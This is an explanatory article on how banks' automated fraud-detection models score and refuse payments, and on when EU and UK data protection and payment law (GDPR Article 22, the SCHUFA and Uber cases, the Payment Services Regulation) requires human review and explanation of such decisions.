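# Human intervention and explanation in fully automated fraud-detection decisions

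## How a fraud model comes to decide about a customer

Payment fraud detection is the attempt to identify the few payments that a criminal has ordered in a customer's name or tricked the customer into ordering. Banks and other firms that execute payments, which EU law calls payment service providers, do most of this work with software. A statistical model estimates how likely it is that a payment is fraudulent, and the firm's systems then allow, delay or refuse it, usually before any employee has seen it. If the estimate is too high, an honest customer can have a payment refused or lose access to their account. Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives people rights against some decisions made by machines alone, including rights to human review and to some explanation of the reasons. What a bank must do to honour those rights depends a good deal on how the decision was made.

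### One payment, from order to refusal

Suppose a customer orders a €1,800 transfer late at night, using a phone they bought that week. The money is the deposit on a flat, so the payee is new. Both the customer and the payee are honest. The bank's model scores the payment 0.83, and the bank refuses it within a second or two.

The score starts from a record that the bank assembles as the order comes in. *Sharing Fraud Intelligence Under the Payment Services Regulation* (Arnal, 2026) lists what the EU's new payment rules allow a provider to use: information about the payer, the payee, the account, the transaction, the device and the session (the login from which the order came), and warnings from other providers. The payer's bank must check the payment before executing it, and the payee's bank must check it again before releasing the money. Such monitoring is already normal practice, but the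 regulation should arrive late in 2027, according to *Payments in 2027* (MMG, 2026), a payment company's calendar of coming changes.

Raw facts such as "€1,800" or "01:10" are of little use until the bank compares them with past behaviour. For example, it can check whether the amount is high for this customer, how long it has known the device, and whether any other customer has ever paid this payee. PYMNTS's *Authorized Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* (2026) describes a survey of US financial institutions in which 70% used such comparisons and 61% used machine learning or other AI.

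The system then applies rules and a model to the record. Rules are fixed conditions that staff write by hand, such as "refuse any payment to an account on our list of known criminal accounts". A model is a formula that a computer has fitted to past payments, and it can take account of combinations that nobody thought to write down. One common type consists of hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree checks the record against a few yes-or-no questions (new device? new payee? after midnight?) and slightly raises or lowers a running total. A last step converts the total into a fraud score between 0 and 1, which is the model's estimate of the probability that the payment is fraudulent. New phones and new payees are common, and neither alone would have produced the score of 0.83.

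If the scores are well calibrated, about 83 of every 100 payments that score 0.83 are fraudulent and 17 are legitimate. The customer with the flat made one of the legitimate payments. Nothing in the record was false, so correcting the data would not have helped.

A score triggers an action only when it exceeds a set value, called a threshold. Suppose this bank asks for an extra identity check above 0.40 and refuses above 0.80. People at the bank chose both thresholds in advance, without any particular customer in mind. A threshold can be much lower than an outsider might expect. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) trained a model on artificial bank-account applications generated from a real bank's data. They set the threshold so that 5% of honest applicants would score above it, which put it at 0.051. An applicant could therefore cross it when the model estimated the chance of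 fraud at only about one in twenty.

No employee looked at the €1,800 because banks handle too many payments, too quickly, for staff to check each one. Holders of cards issued in the European Economic Area made 111.05 billion card payments in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). That is about 3,500 a second, and checking even one in a thousand would mean 111 million reviews a year. Instant transfers leave even less time for checks because the money arrives in ten seconds and the sender's bank cannot call it back the next day, according to EUbusiness' *Settlement in Seconds, Risk in Real Time* (2026). Between 2022 and 2024, the number of instant transfers in the EU countries with full data rose by 98%, and the number of fraudulent ones rose by 175%. Total payment fraud across the Economic Area reached €4.2 billion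 in 2024, up 17% in a year. Newer national figures also show increases. Belgian banks reported €369 million in payment fraud for 2025, up 35%, according to The Brussels Times' *Fraudulent bank transactions cost Belgians €369 million in 2025* (2026). The Irish total grew by more than a quarter, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026). In the UK, losses in the first half of 2026 were 8% higher than a year earlier, according to industry figures in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

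In the usual alert system that Alves and colleagues describe, the highest-scoring cases go to analysts, who make the final decision, and the system accepts the rest. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, give the example of an online shop whose analysts see perhaps 5% of purchases, the ones for which the model's predictions are least certain. In the shop's system, a high score can mean that no analyst reviews the purchase, because the model's output counts as confident.

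### What the firm can do, and what it costs an honest customer

Refusal sits near the middle of the range of actions open to a bank. The table runs from the mildest to the most severe.

| Action | What the firm does | What it costs an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra identity check | Asks for a code, a fingerprint or a call before it executes the payment | A minute, or the payment itself if the code goes to a phone the customer no longer has |
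| Hold | Delays the payment while it makes enquiries | Hours or days, and perhaps a missed deadline |
| Refusal | Declines the payment | Whatever the payment was for, unless the customer has another way to pay |
| Block | Disables a card or a login | Every payment by that route, including food and travel |
| Freeze | Stops access to the account's funds | The use of all the money in the account, rent and wages included |
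| Closure | Ends the relationship | The account itself, and the work of moving salary and standing payments elsewhere |
| Shared fraud marker | Files the case in a database that other firms consult | Refusals by firms that have never dealt with the customer, possibly for years |

The order is only rough. A refusal that loses the customer a flat does more harm than a day without a card. One action may also lead to another. For example, a bank that suspects a thief is using the new phone has reason to block the login as well. A separate test determines whether an action affects a person seriously enough for the special legal rules to apply.

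The bank did not ask this customer for an identity check, and passing one would not have ruled out a scam. Most scam victims would pass too, because in authorised push payment fraud criminals talk the real account holder into sending the money. The EBA and ECB attribute 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024 to manipulation of the payer. Even a customer who confirms both their identity and their wish to pay may have been deceived.

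The marker is important because it passes one firm's suspicion on to all the others. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* that firms filed over 220,000 cases with the UK's National Fraud Database in the first six months of 2026, a record for a first half-year. The EU regulation is meant to limit this harm. Arnal explains that a provider may not end a relationship or hinder a later application solely because of another provider's information, without assessing that information itself. The provider may still keep the information for up to five years after the suspected transaction.

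### Two kinds of error

A false alarm is a legitimate payment or customer that the system treats as fraudulent, and a missed fraud is a fraudulent payment that goes through. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

How a bank weighs missed fraud against false alarms depends partly on who bears the loss. According to the EBA and ECB, customers in the European Economic Area bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024. Since October 2024, UK rules have required providers to reimburse many victims of authorised fraud, normally up to £85,000, and Business Quarter reports that firms returned 65% of such losses in the first half of 2026. A British bank therefore loses money directly when it misses a fraud, while a false alarm mostly harms the customer and affects the bank only through complaints and lost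 business.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact fraud. It depends on how common fraud is to begin with, and that dependence catches many people out. Write *p* for the share of cases that are fraudulent, *r* for the share of fraud that the system catches and *f* for the share of honest cases that it wrongly flags. Then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The account-opening model of Alves and colleagues caught 57.9% of fraud at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If 1,000 of 100,000 applications were fraudulent, the model would flag 579 of them along with 4,950 honest applications. Its precision would be about 10%, meaning that about nine in ten flagged applicants had done nothing wrong. Those applicants could lose access to a bank account or credit. Models trained on this data also tend to raise more false alarms about applicants aged 50 and over than about younger ones.

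Fraud is even harder to detect accurately in bank transfers, because only about 0.002% of them were fraudulent in 2024, or 20 in a million. At the same error rates, a bank would catch 12 frauds in a million transfers and stop 50,000 honest ones. For half of the transfers it stopped to be fraudulent, it would have to keep false alarms down to about 12 in a million. This calculation overstates the problem a little, because the 0.002% leaves out attempts that banks stopped. British banks prevented 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the industry's trade body. Still, fraud is rare enough that refusal thresholds for transfers have to be strict, and a small rise in the false-alarm rate can add far more false alarms than the number of frauds a bank catches.

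### Where the model learned it

The bank in the running case has a refusal threshold of 0.80, so its precision would be above 80% if its scores were well calibrated. The bank mostly can't check that figure.

To train a model, a bank takes a large set of past payments, labels each one fraudulent or legitimate, and lets an algorithm adjust the formula until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The labels come from victims' reports, card disputes and the bank's investigations, and they arrive late. A cardholder may notice a strange purchase only on the monthly statement, and the victim of an investment scam may keep believing in the investment for months. Until the fraud is discovered, the payment is labelled legitimate in the data.

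Labels are also missing for the payments the model refused. A purchase can turn out to be fraudulent only if the firm did not decline it, which Leitão and colleagues call the selective labels problem. The €1,800 never left the account, so nobody will report it stolen, and the bank's records won't show that the payment was legitimate either. If the bank labels refused payments as fraud, the next model is trained on any mistakes among them. If it leaves them out, the next model is trained only on payments that the last one let through. Researchers can fill some gaps with expert judgement, and they can compare two models by how many payments each refuses and how much fraud each misses. Neither method shows whether the bank was right about this customer. A complaint might, so a bank that investigates complaints properly gains evidence about its false alarms that it would otherwise lack.

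A fraud model also becomes outdated, because criminals change their methods in response to the system that stops them. The bank then has to retrain it with the same late and incomplete labels.

### Fraud detection and anti-money-laundering monitoring

Banks also monitor payments to meet a legal duty to detect crime, chiefly the movement of criminal proceeds, and to report suspicions to the authorities. New EU rules on this anti-money-laundering monitoring apply from 10 July 2027, according to MMG's calendar. Fraud detection protects the customer or the firm from loss, and a bank would want to do it even if no law required it. For the €1,800 transfer, the fraud model estimates whether someone is stealing from the customer. A laundering check on the same transfer would examine where the customer's money came from and where it is going, and the customer would be the possible suspect.

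A fraud system must also act before the money leaves, whereas money laundering often shows only in a pattern across weeks of payments. Alves and colleagues note that automated systems for detecting laundering typically raise alerts for human experts to review.

Fraud detection and anti-money-laundering monitoring can use the same payment records and customer profiles, and in some firms the same software and staff. They overlap most often when an account receives the proceeds of a scam. The account holder, called a money mule, passes stolen money on for criminals, sometimes without understanding what it is. The victim's bank sees the transfer as fraud, and the mule's bank sees it as laundering as well. UK Finance's intelligence unit recorded the disruption of 12,438 mules in 2025. A fraud alert can lead a bank to freeze such an account and then report it to the authorities, after which the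 law restricts what the bank may tell the account holder. The bank therefore needs to record the purpose of each action when it takes it.

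## Which fraud actions count as fully automated decisions

When the bank refuses the €1,800 deposit, the customer's rights depend on whether the refusal counts as a fully automated decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the use of personal information, restricts such decisions. If it applies, the bank needs a specific legal ground for letting software decide, and the customer can ask a person to reconsider. Otherwise, only the ordinary data protection rules apply.

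The leading interpretation of the article is *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on the scores of SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that the article applies when three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is "based solely on automated processing", and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. It also held that the article is a prohibition in principle, so a firm can breach it even if no customer has objected. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

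### The three conditions and the €1,800

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU reads the word broadly. The court relied on recital 71, one of the explanatory notes before the regulation's articles, which says a decision "may include a measure". The recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Refusing or delaying a transfer, or disabling a card, easily counts as a decision, even if the bank calls it a security measure.

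The refusal also rests solely on automated processing. Staff chose the threshold, but that is not enough human involvement. People build and configure every system, so if it were enough, no decision would count as fully automated. Having an employee confirm whatever the model recommends is not enough either. Regulators expect the reviewer to be able to change the result and to consider the relevant facts before deciding whether to change it.

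Whether a decision counts as fully automated also depends on when a person intervenes. If an analyst reviews the refused transfer at nine the next morning and releases it, that is human intervention and may spare the customer a loss, but the refusal had already taken effect at ten past one with nobody involved. In an alert system, an analyst decides before the customer is affected.

The hard part is deciding whether the effect is serious enough. A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, for example by ending a contract. Refusing a payment may not have a legal effect, because although an account contract obliges the bank to carry out the customer's orders, it normally also lets the bank refuse orders it suspects. A more promising question is whether the effect is similarly significant. Regulators look at whether a decision can seriously affect a person's circumstances or choices,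 whether its impact lasts, and whether it shuts the person out of something. Any one of these can be enough, so a decision with a short-lived impact can still qualify.

The refusal causes a night of worry if the customer phones in the morning and the deposit arrives in time, but the customer loses a home if the landlord lets the flat to someone else. The bank didn't know which would happen when it refused. It isn't settled whether the test depends on the harm to this customer or the harm such decisions usually do. The CJEU reasoned from lenders' general practice and did not ask how badly the applicant needed her loan. Regulators, however, accept that processing with little impact on most people may significantly affect some, such as those in financial difficulty.

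A bank that must classify its actions in advance can rely only on what it can foresee. It can foresee that some large transfers to new payees are deposits, medical bills or payments to a builder, and that many of these have deadlines. It is safer to assume that Article 22 covers an automated refusal of such a transfer, though the SCHUFA judgment did not concern a single refused payment and a court could disagree.

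### When the score is itself the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information, and that its business partners made the decisions.

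The CJEU held that a credit agency itself takes a decision under Article 22 when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the logic to the applicant, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores.

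The result depends heavily on the facts. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, it was not obvious that a score is a decision, and the judges relied on the referring court's description of what lenders do with it. They might have ruled differently on a score that lenders treated as one consideration among many.

Many banks buy fraud scores from a specialist vendor, or from a consortium whose members pool their data. The first question is whether the supplier is a controller, which decides why and how to use the personal data, or a processor, which only acts on the bank's instructions. *Use of artificial intelligence in e-commerce fraud detection and prevention* (Dumont and Pateraki, 2022) lists signs that a supplier is a controller: it combines one client's data with data from other sources, screens one client's customers against another's records, approves or rejects transactions in real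 time without the client's involvement, or uses the data to train its own models. A consortium supplier almost by definition does the first two. If the supplier is only a processor, the bank remains responsible for the score.

If the supplier is a controller, its position under Article 22 depends on how strongly its clients rely on the score. Bristows, a law firm, reads the judgment as extending Article 22 to service providers that generate scores (*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*). The judges set no threshold percentage, but the finding they relied on suggests measuring the share of people with a bad score whom the bank turns away.

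A bank's reliance on a vendor's fraud score is better measured by how often a high score leads to refusal than by how often the bank and the vendor agree overall. Suppose a vendor scores a million payments and 1,000 of them come out above the bank's threshold. The bank, which also has its own evidence, refuses only 300 of those 1,000, plus 200 others that the vendor rated as safe. The bank and the vendor still agree on 99.91% of payments, because nearly all payments are plainly legitimate. That figure makes the bank look wholly dependent on the vendor, even though a high score leads to refusal only 30% of the time. If the bank refused 960 of the 1,000, its practice would look much more like that of SCHUFA's lenders.

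If a bank relies heavily on a vendor's score, Article 22 applies to the vendor as well as the bank. A bank whose software refuses a payment has made a fully automated decision, even if another firm wrote the software. Both firms may then need a legal ground. The buyer can also face enforcement. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, a Berlin court in August 2026 upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes. Article 22 might still apply to the vendor if the bank adds an employee who nearly always follows the score, because the CJEU looked at how strongly the lender drew on the score, not whether a loan officer signed the refusal.

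So before a bank signs the contract, it needs to settle how much weight the score will carry and make sure it will have enough information about the score to answer a customer, which SCHUFA's clients did not have. The new EU payment rules require a bank to assess shared information for itself before ending a customer relationship because of it. A bank that makes its own assessment also has a better argument that the shared information did not decide the case.

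### Suspension on suspicion of fraud: the Uber cases

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they suspected fraud or when customer ratings fell too low, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France and went to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. It covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, although The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* gives 2020 as the starting year.

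Uber suspended drivers after its systems flagged them as taking needless detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not mean to complete, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The CNIL, the French authority that worked with the Dutch one on the case, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the suspensions were automated decisions because no human took part in them, and that they affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account can't take rides or earn money. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that "these decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," PPC Land reports.

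Uber has appealed, and no court has issued a final ruling yet. The company told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never permanently removed a driver for fraud without human review. It denies ever automating permanent removals of any kind. It also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber added, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), that the authority had examined policies the company "discontinued years ago".

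The figure of 126 covers removals for low ratings in a single year. It excludes drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud, whose number the authority has not published. The defence that matters to banks is that a suspension was only temporary. The authority held that temporary suspensions could still fall under Article 22, but its public account gives no minimum length and does not divide the fine between the suspensions and the failure to inform drivers. Being temporary is therefore not a defence in itself, but it is unclear whether a ten-minute block would have drawn the same penalty.

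Three years earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had ruled on four drivers whose accounts Uber permanently closed for fraud, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati. Uber argued that its software, which applied dozens of rules, only raised the first suspicion, and that two members of its risk team then investigated and decided. On 4 April 2023 the court found that the decisions about three of the drivers were based solely on automated processing. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court found real human involvement plausible in that case. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had not shown that its team's work was much more than symbolic.

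The effect was easier to establish than in a case about temporary suspension because Uber had ended each driver's contract, which is a legal effect, and the drivers could no longer work through the app. In October 2023 the court found that Uber had not complied with the ruling and ordered €584,000 in penalty payments, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

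On the same day in April, the court ruled on a claim by drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, who wanted information about how its systems treated them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that calculating "fraud probability scores" was among the practices that met the test for automated decisions. Calculating a score was enough in this case, whereas in the Uber case the software's detection of suspected fraud had led to the loss of an account. Ola calculated and used the score itself, unlike in SCHUFA, where an outside firm calculated it. After SCHUFA, the better reading is that an internal fraud score counts as a decision only when it largely determines something serious that happens to the person.

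### From a driver's income to a customer's money

Freezing a bank account resembles suspending a driver's account in the ways that mattered to the regulators. In both cases, software acts on a suspicion of dishonesty, and without warning the person loses something they live on. A freeze may be worse, because a suspended Uber driver keeps the money already earned and could perhaps drive for a competitor, while a customer with a frozen account can't use last month's wages to pay the rent. The Dutch authority counted the loss of income through Uber regardless of what drivers might have earned elsewhere. By analogy, a bank should not assume that a freeze is minor just because the customer may have a second account.

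The comparison is much weaker for a single refused payment. An Uber suspension stopped all of a driver's work on the platform, while a refused payment is more like losing one fare. Most customers whose payment is refused can make another. The Uber decision therefore supports counting freezes and complete blocks, but is of little help in classifying the far more common case in which a bank declines one transaction without restricting the account.

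### The case for leaving fraud controls outside

Dumont and Pateraki, of the law firm Hunton, argue that Article 22 probably has limited application to fraud prevention. They read it as covering only serious negative effects, such as loss of a legal right or discrimination. Automatically declining a suspicious purchase often benefits the cardholder by protecting them from a thief. They add that each case needs its own analysis.

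Dumont and Pateraki were writing about online shopping, where their argument is strongest. If a thief in another country tries to buy a television with a stolen card number, refusing the payment does not harm the cardholder and may prevent a large loss. The argument is weaker when the customer is the suspect, because a bank that rejects an account application or freezes a suspected money mule's funds is protecting itself and other people rather than the customer. Uber's suspensions were also of this kind, so the Dutch fine does not refute Dumont and Pateraki's argument about stolen cards.

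Even with stolen cards, the protection goes only to customers whose payments really were fraudulent. If a bank's precision is 80%, 20 of every 100 customers it stops gain nothing, and those 20 are the people likely to need a review. Customers as a group may well be better off with the system and willing to accept an occasional false alarm. That is a good reason for the law to permit automated fraud controls, but it does not reduce the effect on a wrongly blocked customer.

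Recital 71 also suggests that fraud decisions can fall under Article 22, since it lists fraud monitoring and prevention among the purposes for which a law may authorise fully automated decisions. Such authorisation would be pointless if Article 22 never covered fraud decisions. The recital is still consistent with Dumont and Pateraki's narrower point that many individual fraud checks are too mild in effect to count as Article 22 decisions.

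The other argument is that most fraud measures are brief. A bank can hold a payment, check it and release it the same day, and an hour's wait hardly seems comparable to losing a job or a loan. This seems right for holds that do last only an hour, but many end only when an employee gets to them. If the typical hold lasts an hour but one in a hundred lasts three days, a bank that makes 10,000 holds a month leaves 100 customers waiting three days. The bank should classify the measure by those longer waits, because the customers with serious losses will be among them. Repeated holds also matter, since a customer whose regular transfers resemble fraud may face one every week.

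A bank might also describe the hold as a preliminary step and say the real decision comes when an analyst releases or refuses the payment. The CJEU refused to treat SCHUFA's scores as preparatory because three parties were involved and the applicant would otherwise have lost protection. That reasoning does not automatically apply to a single bank. Still, if the hold makes the customer miss a deadline, the hold is the decision that mattered, whatever the analyst decides later.

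### The actions one by one

The table assumes that no person takes part before the action takes effect. If someone does take part and has a real influence on the outcome, Article 22 does not apply to the bank's decision, no matter how severe it is.

| Action | Does Article 22 apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extra identity check | Normally no | The customer can pass it and carry on; if they have no means of passing it, the check works as a refusal or a block |
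| Hold of about an hour | Doubtful, probably no | The delay is short, unless the payment has an imminent deadline |
| Hold of several days | Probably yes for large or urgent payments | The customer may miss rent, a purchase or a legal deadline |
| Refusal of one payment | Doubtful | The effect depends on the payment's purpose and on other ways to pay |
| Block of one card at home | Probably no | Most customers have cash, a transfer or another card |
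| Block of a card abroad | Doubtful, probably yes if it is the only means of payment | The customer may be unable to pay for food, a bed or the journey home |
| Freeze | Yes, unless it lasts only minutes | The customer loses the use of all the money in the account |
| Closure | Yes | It ends a contract, which is a legal effect |
| Shared fraud marker | Yes, if other firms rely on it strongly | It can lead to refusals elsewhere for years |

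The one-hour hold is the easiest of the doubtful cases to fix by design. If the system releases the payment automatically after an hour unless an analyst has found a reason to stop it, the bank can show that the effect is limited. If the payment instead waits until an analyst is free, the hold has no fixed length, and on busy days the bank can no longer argue that its effect is limited because it is short.

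When a bank blocks a card abroad, it usually has the information it needs to judge how seriously the block will affect the customer. The foreign location often helped raise the score, and it also makes a block dangerous for an honest traveller. The bank can see whether the customer holds another working card and whether its phone line is open at that hour. The article probably doesn't cover a block that the customer can lift through the app within minutes, but probably does cover one that takes a visit to a branch in another country to lift.

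The single refused payment is the most common doubtful case and the hardest to classify, because the bank has about a second to decide and rarely knows what the money is for. It can still classify refusals by type of payment. Declining a €40 card purchase is very unlikely to qualify when the customer has another card with them. Refusing a large transfer to a new payee may well qualify when the customer can't put it right before the next working day, and the €1,800 payment belongs in this group. Wrongly treating refusals as not covered is the more serious mistake, because the bank will have taken prohibited decisions, possibly thousands of them, and left each customer without safeguards the law required. Wrongly treating them as covered only means that the bank offers some reviews it did not owe.

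## What the law allows to be automated, and on what conditions

Even if refusing the €1,800 is a fully automated decision with a significant effect, the bank may let software make it, provided that one of the three exceptions in Article 22 applies and the customer gets certain safeguards. Other laws add conditions for particular actions. New EU payment rules set out what a bank must do when it finds a payment suspicious, and anti-money-laundering rules require a person to take part in some decisions about accounts. The UK now permits most automated decisions if they have safeguards, while the United States has no general rule.

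### The three exceptions in the GDPR

The first exception covers decisions necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the customer. An account contract obliges the bank to execute payments quickly and protect the money from theft, and no bank could do both with staff alone. But regulators read "necessary" narrowly, so a firm can't rely on the exception just because software is cheaper if a less intrusive method would work as well.

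How well the exception fits therefore depends on how much time the bank has. Nobody can review an instant transfer that must arrive within ten seconds. An ordinary transfer has until the end of the next business day, so the bank may need software to stop the €1,800 at ten past one in the morning, but it hardly needs software to decide alone to refuse the transfer permanently. Freezing an account at once is justified because a thief can empty it in seconds, but an employee could review the case by the second day. Closure is the hardest action to fit under this exception, because there is no hurry once the account is frozen.

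The second exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, if the same law lays down suitable measures to protect the person. Recital 71 mentions fraud monitoring and the security and reliability of the firm's own service, but does not itself authorise automated decisions. A bank that relies on this exception has to point to a particular law and the safeguards in it. A general duty to prevent fraud is weak support, since a bank could often meet that duty while leaving the final decision to staff.

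Explicit consent, the third exception, is a poor basis for fraud control. Consent is valid only if the customer can refuse it, and withdraw it later, without being penalised. If a bank let customers opt out of fraud checks, criminals would opt out. If it turned away everyone who declined, the remaining customers' consent would not be freely given. Consent might still work for an optional extra, such as a stricter setting that customers can switch on.

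The exception a bank relies on also determines what the customer can demand. If it relies on contract or consent, the bank must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If it relies on a law that authorises the automated decision, that law sets the safeguards, which may differ.

The GDPR sets stricter conditions for special categories of data, which include health, religion and trade union membership. A fully automated decision may use them only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A fraud model can take in such data unintentionally, because a payment history may include payments to a clinic, church or union. The new payment regulation allows banks to process special categories where necessary and in the public interest, if they limit and record access to the data, train their staff and use protections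 such as encryption. This provision helps with the legal basis for using the data, but a bank still has less to explain if it keeps those payees out of the model.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill to amend several EU digital laws. Article 22 now gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, with three exceptions. The bill would instead list the cases in which firms may take such decisions. It would keep the same three grounds and the right to human intervention.

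The bill's most important change for banks is to the contract exception. A decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank would then have a much better case for automatically refusing an ordinary transfer, because having time for human review would no longer weaken its case. Automatically closing an account would still be difficult to justify, since the bank would have to show that the contract required the decision at all.

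The case for the change is that it would give firms certainty, since a firm that handles millions of payments would not have to prove that it couldn't have hired more reviewers. The case against it is that the word "necessary" is one of the few things that now make a firm consider whether to automate a decision at all. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can each amend or drop the provision. A bank has to comply with the present wording until an amendment takes effect.

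### The Payment Services Regulation: status and dates

The EU regulation that will govern suspended and refused payments is close to adoption. Negotiators reached a deal in November 2025, which the European Parliament announced in *Payment services deal*. The detailed wording followed in a compromise text dated 17 April, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). Parliament's economic committee approved the regulation on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives 14 December as the date of the final vote.

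Under the April text, the regulation enters into force 20 days after publication and applies 21 months after that. If the EU publishes it in January 2027, banks will have to comply from late October or November 2028, about a year later than the date MMG gives in its calendar. Radiocor's *Ue*, an Italian news agency report on the Council vote, gives a range of 18 to 21 months from publication. The article numbers below follow the April text and may change in the published version.

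### Suspend, ask, then decide

Under Article 65, a bank may not refuse an authorised payment that meets the terms of the account contract unless the law provides otherwise. Fraud is the main exception. The bank must suspend a payment when it has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect that the payment is fraudulent.

For an ordinary transfer, the bank must then tell the customer what information or action it needs, with enough detail for the customer to understand the risk the bank has identified. The bank must make all reasonable efforts to reach the customer before the payment falls due at the end of the next business day, and the customer must be able to reach the bank at any time. The bank then reassesses the payment and either executes or refuses it.

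If the €1,800 was an ordinary transfer, refusing it outright within two seconds would break these rules. The bank should instead suspend the payment and message the customer to ask who the payee is. The customer could reply with the tenancy agreement, and the landlord could still have the deposit the next day. This exchange gives the bank evidence that was not in the record when the model scored the payment, though it won't always expose a scam, since a deceived customer may give the same answers in good faith.

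The sequence arose from a concern about the GDPR. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency Summary Note on fraud prevention* (2025) explains that some member states wanted the refusal rules to fit data protection law better. The government then chairing the Council's meetings therefore redrafted the rules so that only the initial suspension would rely on automated processing. Notification, further information and an assessment would come before the final decision.

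This is a sensible division of work, but Article 65 does not guarantee it, because it requires an assessment without saying that a person must carry it out. A bank could send an automatic question, feed the answer back into the model and let the software refuse the payment. The final decision would then be as automated as the first. A later human decision also does not help a customer who loses the flat during the suspension.

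Customers can expect more information than they get now. Under the current Payment Services Directive, a bank that refuses a payment gives its reasons "if possible" and a procedure for correcting any factual mistakes behind the refusal. That procedure doesn't help the customer with the deposit, because every fact in the record was right. Unless the law prohibits notification, Article 65 instead requires the bank to give its specific reasons and, where applicable, a procedure for correcting the decision itself. Recital 86g describes this procedure as a way to correct the assessment or reverse the refusal. The bank may not charge a fee for refusing a payment it suspects is fraudulent.

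### The ten-second exemption

The duty to contact the customer first does not apply to instant transfers, because there is no time. The bank decides using its monitoring and any other information it has. If it refuses the transfer, it must tell the customer the specific reasons within ten seconds of receiving the order. Software must therefore produce the explanation as well as the decision.

Automation cannot be limited to the first step for instant transfers, because the first decision is also the last, so all of the customer's protection comes afterwards. On an ordinary transfer, the bank may also decide without the customer's answer if it has tried and failed to get one in time, but by then it has had at least a day to have an employee look at the case.

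When a bank refuses an instant transfer, it could offer an ordinary transfer in the refusal message. Many customers would find that tolerable, but it would not help someone who has to pay within the hour. Banks could still be tempted to treat the exemption as permission to refuse instant transfers freely, on the theory that customers can always try again by ordinary transfer.

### An unusual payment is not enough

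Under Article 65, a payment being unusual is not by itself an objectively justified reason to suspect fraud. Recital 86f adds that an unusual payment can be an early warning that calls for further investigation. Under the same recital, banks should consider the circumstances of the individual payment together with what they know about current fraud.

The rule is awkward for anomaly detection, a common method in which a model measures how far a payment departs from the customer's habits, so a high score means only that the payment is unusual. The bank's model in the running case has a better basis for its scores because it learned from past payments that turned out to be fraudulent. A new phone, a new payee and a late hour are each merely unusual, but a well-calibrated score of 0.83 gives the bank a reason to suspect fraud beyond the payment being unusual.

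It is uncertain whether a court would accept a score as an objectively justified reason, and the regulation sets no minimum probability. A threshold of 0.80 is much easier to defend than one near 0.05, the level at which the account-opening model described earlier flagged applicants. A bank would also have a stronger case if it could point to specific evidence, such as a payee account that another bank had reported. Article 83 requires monitoring systems to consider several such factors, including stolen login details, known fraud scenarios and signs of malware.

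The regulation also prevents a bank from refusing a payment solely because of the payee name check, which compares the name the customer typed with the account holder's name. Married names, trading names and typing errors cause mismatches. A customer who has seen the mismatch warning has the right to go ahead with the payment.

### Does the regulation authorise automated refusals?

The GDPR's second exception applies only if a law authorises the automated decision and lays down safeguards. There is a good argument that the new regulation will be such a law, at least for instant transfers. Banks must monitor every payment before executing it and must suspend the ones they have reason to suspect. For an instant transfer they have ten seconds, and only software can do this in that time, so the duty would make little sense without permission to automate. Recital 86f also accepts that a bank may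 refuse or suspend a payment solely by automated means, but only if it has applied suitable measures to protect the customer's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.

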